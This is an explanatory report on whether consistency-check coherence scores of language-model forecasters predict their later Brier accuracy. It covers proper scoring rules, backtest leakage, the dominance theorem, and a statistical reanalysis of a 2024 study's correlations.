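# Do coherence scores taken before questions resolve predict the later Brier accuracy of AI forecasters?

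## Scoring a forecaster before and after questions resolve

A language model can serve as a forecaster by reading a yes/no question about the future and returning a probability. In this report, a forecaster is one model with one fixed prompt and set-up, so the same model under two prompts counts as two forecasters. Accuracy is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match what happened, so it can only be measured after the questions resolve, which is when their true answers become known. Coherence is how well the probabilities fit with one another, and it can be measured before any question resolves. For example, a forecaster that gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 60% chance that the same candidate will not win is incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

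If coherence scores predict later accuracy, they could stand in for accuracy on questions whose answers lie years away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) argue for this use because long-range questions matter a great deal for decisions and waiting for their answers is not feasible. For their case to hold, coherent forecasters must be more accurate, and not only because strong models are good at both. The link must also persist once developers start to tune their forecasters for coherence, and it must extend to distant questions and to models newer than the ones researchers have tested.

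### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 80% | yes (1) | 0.04 |
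| Will the strike last past Friday? | 30% | no (0) | 0.09 |
| Will the bill pass by June? | 60% | no (0) | 0.36 |

The mean Brier score is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163. Lower is better, so this forecaster did better than one that always answers 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. If it had put 90% on the bill instead of 60%, the third entry would have been 0.81 and the mean about 0.313, which is worse than always answering 50%.

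The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that meteorologists were hedging by reporting whatever the scoring system rewarded instead of what they believed. His score removes that incentive. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a report of 70% scores 0.21 on average, a report of 50% scores 0.25, and a report of 100% scores 0.30.

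Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2, twice the range of the modern score. In his ten-day example, the forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

No forecaster's expected Brier score can fall below p(1 − p), so questions that are nearly coin-flips yield worse scores than questions that are nearly certain. Two Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same questions. Even then, a stronger language model can score worse than a weaker one because its training data stop earlier, as Paleka and colleagues point out.

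### Why past questions are a poor substitute for waiting

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the gold standard as asking the forecaster unresolved questions and scoring its answers as the events resolve. That can take months or years. Researchers who need a result sooner run a backtest, in which they ask the forecaster to answer as if from a past date about events between then and now.

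Look-ahead bias can inflate a language model's score when its training data already contains the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that if the training text contains both the announcement of a loan and a later report that the company's shares jumped, the model can reproduce the jump without inferring anything. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect for trading signals drawn from news headlines. It compared models whose training text stopped before each test year with a newer model from the same family whose text covered the test years. The Sharpe ratio of the resulting portfolio (return per unit of risk) rose from 3.20 to 3.65 with the newer model. One other model family showed the same pattern, and a third, which was weak overall, did not.

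Even a slight leak of the answer is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull of the honest forecast towards the true outcome. If a model's honest forecast for an event that happened is 40%, its squared error is 0.36. If leaked text moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and the error drops to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that full memorisation would bring.

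Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff cannot by itself distinguish a leak from a legitimate advantage, because models also do better on events close to their cutoff, where their background knowledge is fresher. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so no outcome could be in the training data, and four of the five still failed the check.

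Leaks also come from the questions and the tools. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that can tell it is being backtested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have resolved yet. Search engines with a date filter can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned pages about American electoral procedure, although that association became strong only after the events of January 2021.

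Zhang and Stadie conclude that backtests remain usable with one clean reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers. At the cutoffs they tested, they found no significant leak in five models that had looked suspicious. But the uncertainty about leaks explains why a measure that needs no outcomes is appealing.

Leakage of outcomes into training data can also distort any study that compares coherence with accuracy on past questions. A model that had memorised every outcome would correctly assign each question a probability of 0% or 100%, and those forecasts would also be perfectly coherent. Leakage could therefore produce a correlation between the two scores even if the models had no forecasting skill. Paleka, Sudhir and their co-authors guarded against this by using only events after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested.

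### Coherence and the ten checks

A set of probabilities is coherent when one probability distribution agrees with all of them. Checking this in full is impractical for a model that will answer any question in any wording, so researchers test one logical rule (a consistency check) at a time on a small group of related questions (a tuple).

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using these checks for evaluation in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to evaluate models that outperform people, whose answers no human can verify but can still check for logical consistency. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

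*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested chess engines, models that make legal judgments, and forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Even Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, sometimes evaluated the same position very differently after the board was rotated. The forecasting test used 380 questions with 1,220 variants and four checks, and counted a violation as strong when it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 committed strong violations on 10.9% of negated pairs, 12.5% of paraphrased questions, 16.0% of series that can only move one way with time, such as the men's 100-metre record, and 58.8% of checks on Bayes' rule, which links the two conditional probabilities of a pair of events. GPT-3.5-turbo did much worse on the first three checks and only somewhat worse on Bayes' rule, at 68.6%. When the models were asked the identical question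 four times, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Paleka and colleagues expanded the set to ten checks. In the table, P(A) is the probability the forecaster gives for event A. The forecaster receives each question in a tuple as a separate query, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

| Check | What it compares | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | an event and its opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
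| PARAPHRASE | two wordings, A and B, of one event | P(A) = P(B) |
| CONSEQUENCE | A, and an event B that A implies | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| ANDOR | two events, their "and" and their "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| AND | two events and their "and" | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| OR | two events and their "or" | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
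| BUT | A, "B without A", and "A or B" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A and B) |
| COND | A, B given A, and both | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CONDCOND | a chain of three events | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| EXPEVIDENCE | A, with and without the evidence B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The last rule is the least familiar. One of the paper's tuples includes the questions of whether the space industry will earn over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. A forecaster might give the Democrats a 60% chance of winning, and the trillion-dollar year a 10% chance if they win and a 20% chance if they do not. To be coherent with those answers, its unconditional probability for the trillion-dollar year must be 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40, which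 is 14%.

Some checks are easier to pass than others. CONSEQUENCE, AND and OR set only bounds, so a range of answers can pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, failing only BUT, COND and CONDCOND, where for instance 0.5 × 0.5 does not equal 0.5. Such a forecaster is useless because it cannot separate likely events from unlikely ones, so a good score on the easy checks is weak evidence of accuracy by itself.

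### Putting a number on a violation

Forecasters almost never satisfy a coherence equation exactly. The same model may forecast 48% on one run and 50% on the next, so a strict pass/fail rule would reject nearly all forecasters. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of a violation in two ways.

The arbitrage metric measures incoherence in money. It treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market where a trader can bet against them. If the prices are incoherent, the trader can choose a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, called a Dutch book. With fixed prices, the trader could repeat these bets forever, so the profit would be infinite however small the incoherence. The metric avoids this by using a logarithmic market maker, an automated bookmaker whose price shifts with each trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r earns ln r −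 ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. The score of a tuple is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

Take a forecaster that gives 60% to A and 60% to not-A. The trader moves both prices to 50%. If A happens, the trader loses 0.182 on A and gains 0.223 on not-A; if A does not happen, the two amounts swap places. Either way the profit is about 0.041. For NEGATION in general the guaranteed profit is

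V = −2 ln( √[P(A) × (1 − P(not A))] + √[(1 − P(A)) × P(not A)] )

When the two probabilities add up to 1, the expression inside the logarithm equals 1 and V is zero. With 60% and 60%, the expression equals 2 × √0.24, or 0.980, and V is again 0.041. With 50% and 60%, it equals √0.20 + √0.30, or 0.995, and V is about 0.010. Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as failing its check when V reaches 0.01, which is about the score of a forecaster whose probabilities for a Republican and a Democratic presidential win total 110%. They acknowledge that this threshold is a convention. A pair of 50% and 51% scores only about 0.0001.

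The arbitrage metric corrects a weakness in the earlier measure by Fluri and colleagues, which for NEGATION was the distance of the two probabilities' sum from 1. On that measure, the pair 50% and 60% scores the same as the pair 89% and 1%, since both sums are off by ten points. But 89% for A implies 11% for not-A, eleven times the 1% the forecaster gave. The arbitrage metric gives that pair about 0.057, nearly six times the score of the milder pair. PARAPHRASE and COND also have closed formulas, and the researchers compute the profit numerically for the remaining seven checks. Every check is scored in the same unit, profit, so they can average across checks to get one coherence score per forecaster.

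The frequentist metric compares a forecaster with a hypothetical one that simulates the world many times and reports how often the event occurred. The hypothetical forecaster's answers would be slightly incoherent through sampling error alone. The metric measures how many standard deviations a tuple lies from what such a forecaster would give, rescaled so that the number of simulations drops out. For NEGATION, it is the distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1, divided by the square root of P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)), with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. A tuple fails above 0.129, which corresponds to a 99% confidence test against a forecaster with 400 simulations. The pair 50% and 59% just passes at 0.128, while 50% and 60% fails at about 0.143, so the two metrics start failing pairs at nearly the same point. Lower is better on both metrics, and a positive correlation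 with the Brier score means that more coherent forecasters are more accurate.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

A claim that coherence predicts accuracy can mean that coherence scores rank forecasters by accuracy, that they identify a single forecaster's wrong answers, or that raising coherence raises accuracy. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Someone who must choose one of ten forecasters before any question resolves needs a way to rank them. The relevant evidence is the correlation across forecasters between coherence scores and later accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found a positive correlation for their combined scores, with wide variation among single checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 across models that forecast stock returns. Research on chess gives some reason for caution, since Fluri and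 colleagues found that the consistency of differently designed engines need not follow their playing strength.

A coherence violation shows that at least one forecast in a set is wrong, but not which one, as when a forecaster gives 60% to both A and not-A. Coherent forecasts can also be very inaccurate. A forecaster that gives 1% to A and 99% to not-A is perfectly coherent, but if A happens, its Brier score on the pair is 0.98. A correlation across models does not show whether sets of related questions with large violations contain the worse forecasts more often than chance, so that has to be tested separately.

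To test whether coherence improves accuracy, researchers can make a forecaster more coherent and check whether its Brier score falls. Geometry guarantees that one kind of repair will lower the score, but doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Results in practice are mixed. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which improved coherence on only some checks. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues used the trader's prices from the arbitrage calculation as corrected forecasts. This made the forecaster more coherent on the checks used for the repair but did not reliably improve its accuracy. The trained method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cut the Brier score from 0.1517 to between 0.1369 and 0.1385 in three training runs.

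## What incoherence proves about accuracy, and what it cannot

For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better Brier score on the same questions, however the events turn out. The statistician Bruno de Finetti began the study of this effect, and Dennis Lindley extended it in 1982 to many other scoring rules, though his version holds only after the forecasts are transformed. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved it without that transformation for every proper scoring rule and any finite list of events. They also proved that no other set of forecasts scores at least as well as a coherent set in every possible outcome.

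One forecast dominates another if it scores better in every possible outcome. Philosophers use dominance to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces the original version of that argument to James M. Joyce in 1998.

Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, A and B, where A can happen only if B does. A forecast of 95% for A and 55% for B is therefore incoherent. The table shows the summed squared error for that forecast, for the coherent alternative in their paper (60% and 90%), and for the closest coherent forecast (75% and 75%).

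| What happens | 95% and 55% | 60% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| B only | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts score better than the incoherent one in every row, but neither always beats the other. The 60% and 90% forecast scores better if only B happens, and the 75% and 75% forecast scores better otherwise.

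### Why the nearest coherent forecast always scores better

The proof is easiest to follow as geometry. A pair of forecasts is a point in a square, so 60% for A and 60% for not-A is the point (0.6, 0.6). Exactly one of A and not-A must happen, so the possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). De Finetti showed that a forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible outcomes. The coherent forecasts for A and not-A are therefore the points on the straight line between those two corners. With more questions, the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube, and the coherent forecasts form a solid shape with flat sides.

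The sum of the squared errors is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that turns out to be true. Let p be an incoherent forecast, q the coherent forecast nearest to it, and v any possible outcome. Then

|v − p|² = |v − q|² + |q − p|² + 2 (v − q)·(q − p)

The last term is a dot product, which is negative when two arrows point in broadly opposite directions. Here it cannot be negative. If it were, a small step from q towards v would lead closer to p. That step would stay among the coherent forecasts, because their set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. But q is already the coherent forecast nearest to p, so no such step can exist. Dropping the last term leaves

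|v − p|² − |v − q|² ≥ |q − p|²

The left side is the gain from replacing p with q, and the right side is the squared distance between them. The gain is certain because v can be any possible outcome. In the table, moving from 95% and 55% to 75% and 75% changes each forecast by 0.2, so the gain must be at least 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It is 0.08 in the first and last rows and 0.48 in the middle one.

No other repair can guarantee a gain of more than |q − p|². If the outcomes occurred with the probabilities in q, moving to q would gain exactly |q − p|² on average, and moving anywhere else would gain less. Any other repair therefore gains less than |q − p|² in at least one outcome.

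*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) restates the theorem to include the size of the gain under any proper scoring rule, with a different measure of distance for each rule. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. The trader's profit from each price change exactly equals the improvement in this score, so the arbitrage metric is the largest improvement that a repair can guarantee.

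Three of the ten checks include conditional questions, such as "Given that A happens, will B happen?", which become void if the condition fails. The COND rule multiplies two probabilities, so its coherent forecasts form a curved surface and the straight-line argument does not apply directly. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) extends the argument to these questions. A void question carries no penalty, and under that convention the same forecasts are coherent whether coherence is defined by scoring or by betting.

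Suppose a forecaster answers 50% to all three COND questions. Its summed squared error is 0.75 if A happens and 0.50 if it doesn't. Coherent forecasts of about 58% for A, 63% for B given A, and 37% for A and B together would reduce these sums to about 0.715 and 0.467.

### How much a repair is worth

If a forecaster gives 60% to both A and its opposite, the nearest coherent forecast is 50% for each. Whether or not A happens, this repair lowers the summed squared error from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, a reduction of 0.02 in total, or 0.01 per question. By a formula from Hess and Levine, the total reduction for an event and its opposite is half the square of the amount by which the sum of the two probabilities differs from 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss by 0.1, so repairing them to 45% and 55% lowers the total error by 0.005, or 0.0025 per question.

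The gain is even smaller in larger tuples, because the same violation is spread over more forecasts. If the two sides of the equation differ by ten percentage points, the repair improves the Brier score by 0.0025 per question for NEGATION or PARAPHRASE, about 0.0011 for BUT and about 0.0006 for ANDOR, unless another limit, such as a probability of 0%, constrains the repair.

The guarantee covers the tuple as a whole, not each question in it. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to both A and not-A, and the repair changes both forecasts to 50%. If A happens, the squared error on A rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error on not-A falls from 0.36 to 0.25. The total error falls from 0.52 to 0.50, even though the forecast for A is worse. In the repair experiment by Paleka and colleagues, the corrected forecaster returns only the new answer to the original question, so the guarantee does not cover that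 answer on its own.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101 on its benchmark, while superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, an improvement of 0.01 takes about seven months, and one of 0.0025 takes about two months.

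In the 2024 test by Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had a Brier score of 0.185 and an average NEGATION violation of 0.036 on the arbitrage metric. Repairing a NEGATION violation improves the Brier score by at most a quarter of the arbitrage score per question, so perfectly repairing these pairs would have improved the model's score by at most 0.009. By comparison, the model beat a forecaster that always answers 50% by 0.065.

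### Why a strong correlation needs a common cause

A forecaster's Brier score on a set of related questions equals the score of its forecasts after they are repaired to be coherent, plus the gain from the repair. If forecasters differed only in that gain, incoherence, measured by the gain, would correlate perfectly with the Brier score, however small the differences. But forecasters also differ in many other ways, which can make the correlation much weaker. For example, if the repaired scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 across forecasters, the gains had a standard deviation of 0.003, and the two were unrelated, the correlation would be only about 0.15.

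The combined coherence scores in the 2024 test have correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 with the Brier score. If the gains from repair there were as small as in this example, most of that correlation would have to come from a common cause that makes a model's answers both more coherent and more accurate. General capability is an obvious candidate, and random variation in the answers is another. If a forecaster's answers to A and not-A each contain an independent random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the errors add 0.01 to the expected Brier score on each question. Repair removes only half of this on average, because the other half comes from errors that shift the pair from one coherent forecast to another and so create no violation.

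The forecasting company FutureSearch reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy on its own benchmark of nine AI agents. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, was also the most accurate, and its forecasts had to move by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question to become consistent. The least consistent agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, was the least accurate and needed an average change of 2.04 points. If every forecast moved by that average amount, making the Sonnet agent's forecasts consistent would lower its Brier score by only about 0.0004, far too little for the correction itself to explain much of a difference in accuracy. However, nine agents on a company's own benchmark are limited evidence.

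The mechanical effect of incoherence on Brier scores can matter more where violations are large and accuracy varies little between models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* measures incoherence by the largest change any single probability needs to make the set coherent. For the least coherent of its fifteen models, this averaged about 20 percentage points over sets of fourteen questions. A change of that size in one of the fourteen probabilities would account for about 0.003 of the Brier score per question, and in all fourteen, about 0.04. The fifteen models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, a difference of 0.019. Some of the strong rank correlation in that test may therefore come directly from this mechanical effect.

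### What incoherence leaves out

The true probabilities of events are always coherent, so an incoherent forecast must differ from them. For an event and its opposite, the forecast's squared error against the true probabilities is the sum of two parts, the squared distance from the forecast to the nearest coherent forecast and the squared distance from there to the truth. Only the first part can be calculated before the questions resolve. Suppose the true chance of A is 30%, and a forecast gives 60% to both A and not-A. Its total squared error is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The nearest coherent forecast is 50% for each, so incoherence accounts for 0.02 of the error, and the other 0.08 remains after the correction.

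A coherent forecaster can therefore be less accurate than an incoherent one. If the true chance of A is again 30%, a forecaster that gives 60% to A and 40% to not-A is coherent, but its squared error against the true chances is 0.18, nearly twice that of the forecaster that gives 60% to both. The theorem compares a forecaster only with a repaired version of itself, so it does not rank different forecasters.

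Incoherence proves that a forecaster has made an error only if the questions are related exactly as the check assumes. If a question meant to be the opposite of A leaves room for a third result, the two probabilities need not add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to reject sets of questions with this kind of fault.

### Coherent forecasters that know nothing

An extreme case is a forecaster certain of one detailed future, such as the one in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. It is coherent on any set of questions because its answers are all true in one possible world. It gives only probabilities of 0% and 100%, so its Brier score is the share of questions it gets wrong. To beat a forecaster that always answers 50%, it would have to be right on more than three quarters of the questions. No other forecast dominates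 it, but only because none can match its perfect score in the one world it describes.

The forecaster that always answers 50% fails only the BUT, COND and CONDCOND checks, but it has the opposite fault of never favoring either outcome. The table gives the size of each violation on the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Result when every answer is 50% | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
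| PARAPHRASE | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| ANDOR | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| OR | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | 0 |
| BUT | 0.5 instead of 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.170 |
| COND | 0.5 × 0.5 instead of 0.5 | 0.069 |
| CONDCOND | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 instead of 0.5 | 0.185 |

The three failures are large, since a tuple fails at 0.01, but the average over the ten checks is only about 0.042. On questions made from news articles, Paleka and colleagues found averages of 0.030 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.06 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model they counted among the best of its time. A forecaster with no knowledge would therefore have looked more coherent than o1-mini on the combined score.

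A slightly more careful forecaster could pass all ten checks without knowing anything about the world by treating every basic question as an independent coin flip. It would give 50% to each event, 25% to "both A and B", 75% to "either A or B" and 50% to "B given A". It would only have to recognise the logical structure of each question, which is often clear from the wording, as in "Will both of the following occur?" Its Brier score on the basic questions would still be 0.25.

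Paleka and colleagues expect that staying consistent across many different checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. That may well be true of AI models that have not been trained to pass the checks, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from the theorem. How closely coherence tracks accuracy among real forecasters therefore has to be measured.

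## The 2024 test: ten consistency checks against Brier scores

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasters with lower Brier scores also had lower coherence scores. They computed Brier scores for fifteen forecasters on questions with known answers, and coherence scores on tuples of related questions. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, but two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, were not released until September 2024, so their forecasts must date from after the events. The test is therefore a backtest, and only the models' training cutoffs, which all fall before the events, keep the answers out of their training data.

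### Two sets of questions

The market questions, which form the first set, come from the forecasting site Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money. The researchers kept only questions that resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and had originally been scheduled to resolve in that window. The second condition excludes questions that resolved early, which would add too many yes answers because a question like "Will this happen by 2030?" usually resolves early only if the event happens. More than 500 questions met both conditions, and 242 of them passed GPT-4o's screening for clear wording and precise resolution criteria.

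To create the news questions, the researchers collected 1,019 articles from July and August 2024 and used language models to turn the suitable ones into yes/no questions, of which 221 passed the quality checks. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the answer to nearly all such questions would be yes. To correct for this, the researchers had GPT-4o write variations on each question with a different country, company or subject. For example, a question about whether India would report a successful winter crop of wheat and rapeseed led to others about wheat and hazelnuts in Turkey and wheat and pistachios in Iran.

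A model with internet access, from the search company Perplexity, looked up the answers. The researchers discarded the questions it could not settle, which left 2,621, and scored accuracy on 1,000 of those. At most 221 of the 1,000 came directly from an article, so most were machine-generated variations.

Some of the recorded answers are wrong. On the market questions, where the researchers could compare its answers with the official ones, the Perplexity model was wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. Because of these errors, they measured accuracy with the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives 99.9% to something that happened, but the data set records that it did not, the squared error is 0.998, and it cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty is 6.9, as much as the forecaster would lose in total by answering 50% on ten questions.

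For each of the ten checks, the researchers built 200 tuples from market questions and 300 from news questions. GPT-4o wrote the combined questions, such as "Will both of the following occur?" Many pairs of questions make no sense together, such as Donald Trump's election and a new men's deadlift record, an example from one of the researchers' prompts. They therefore had a language model rate 2,000 candidate combinations by how reasonable it would be to ask about them together, and kept the highest-rated ones.

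Every forecaster except o1-preview answered 5,000 tuples in a full run, which took 15,000 separate forecasts. Because o1-preview was expensive, it answered only 50 tuples per check.

The tuples drew on all 2,621 news questions, while the Brier score used only 1,000 and left out combined questions such as "A and B". An incoherent answer to a combined question therefore doesn't affect the Brier score, which limits how much of the correlation can come from incoherence directly worsening that score.

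### Fifteen forecasters from nine models

The researchers used two prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked for only a probability. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they asked the model to write out its reasoning first, and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the probability from the text. The forecasters had no search engine or human forecasts, only the question, its resolution criteria, its dates and what they had learned in training.

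| Model | Basic prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | both question sets | not tested |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | both | both |
| GPT-4o-mini | both | both |
| o1-mini | not tested | both |
| o1-preview | not tested | both |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both | both |
| Llama 3.1 8B | excluded | both |
| Llama 3.1 70B | market questions only | both |
| Llama 3.1 405B | market questions only | both |

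The chain-of-thought prompt, which eight of the fifteen forecasters received, contains an error. It asks for a small probability if the question is unlikely to resolve NO, which is the reverse of what the researchers must have meant. The models may well have answered as intended anyway.

The researchers excluded every forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. They gave Llama 3.1 8B with the basic prompt as an example. They reasoned that including forecasters this poor would have unfairly helped their case, presumably because such forecasters are both inaccurate and incoherent. The same rule probably explains why the two larger Llama models with the basic prompt appear in the plot for market questions but not in the plot for news questions.

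Filtering out very inaccurate forecasters is fair in a test, but it can't be done in practice because it requires the outcomes that coherence scores are meant to replace. Someone comparing forecasters on unresolved questions would have to keep the very inaccurate ones. This would do no harm if they are as incoherent as the researchers feared, but one that stays close to 50% on everything could score quite well on coherence.

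The paper shows individual Brier scores mainly as points on plots. They run from roughly 0.17 to 0.23 on market questions and from roughly 0.14 to 0.24 on news questions. This is a fairly narrow range, from useful forecasts to ones barely better than answering 50% every time.

### What correlates and what does not

The table gives the correlation between each coherence score and the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means the more coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

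| Check | Arbitrage, market | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, market | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
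| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The combined scores correlate positively with the Brier score in all four columns. The twenty correlations for single checks are also all positive on market questions, but five of the twenty are negative on news questions. The most striking case is NEGATION, which measures how well a forecaster's answers to a question and its opposite fit together. Its correlation falls from 0.60 on market questions to −0.36 on news questions, so using it to choose a forecaster for the news questions would have been slightly worse than choosing at random.

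PARAPHRASE is also a weak predictor of Brier scores on news questions. Paleka and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023, when Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods.

The researchers observe that combining the checks seems to improve the correlation. This holds best for the frequentist metric on market questions, where the combined score's correlation reaches 0.85 and only COND does better. On news questions, AND, BUT, COND and CONDCOND each beat the combined score on both metrics, because it averages these four informative checks with six that are almost uninformative or correlate in the wrong direction.

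If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of r means that the more coherent of two randomly chosen forecasters is also the more accurate one with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That probability is about 82% for the best of the combined scores (r = 0.85) and about 66% for the worst (r = 0.49), compared with 50% for random guessing.

### How firm these numbers are

The paper gives no margins of error for the correlations. A rough margin can be worked out from the number of forecasters in each plot, which is 14 for market questions and 12 for news questions. The usual method first converts the correlation r into

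z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n forecasters. For COND's 0.92 with 14 forecasters, z is 1.589 and the standard error is 0.302. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from 0.998 to 2.180, and converting back gives correlations from 0.76 to 0.97.

This calculation treats the forecasters as independent, but they are not. The 14 points in the market plot come from nine models, because five appear under both prompts, and the 12 points in the news plot come from the same nine. Two forecasters built on one model share its training data and most of its knowledge, so the second adds less information than a new model would. The last column of the table shows the pessimistic case, in which the second forecaster adds nothing and n is effectively nine.

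| Correlation | Value | 95% interval, all forecasters | 95% interval, n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COND, arbitrage, market | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Combined, frequentist, market | 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.95 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| Combined, arbitrage, market | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.87 | −0.08 to 0.91 |
| Combined, frequentist, news | 0.66 | 0.14 to 0.89 | −0.01 to 0.92 |
| Combined, arbitrage, news | 0.49 | −0.12 to 0.83 | −0.26 to 0.87 |
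| NEGATION, arbitrage, news | −0.36 | −0.77 to 0.27 | −0.83 to 0.40 |

The intervals are wide. Three of the four combined scores have correlations clearly above zero if every forecaster counts in full, but only one does if each model counts once. The negative correlation for NEGATION is also compatible with zero, so the data do not show that coherence on this check predicts either better or worse accuracy.

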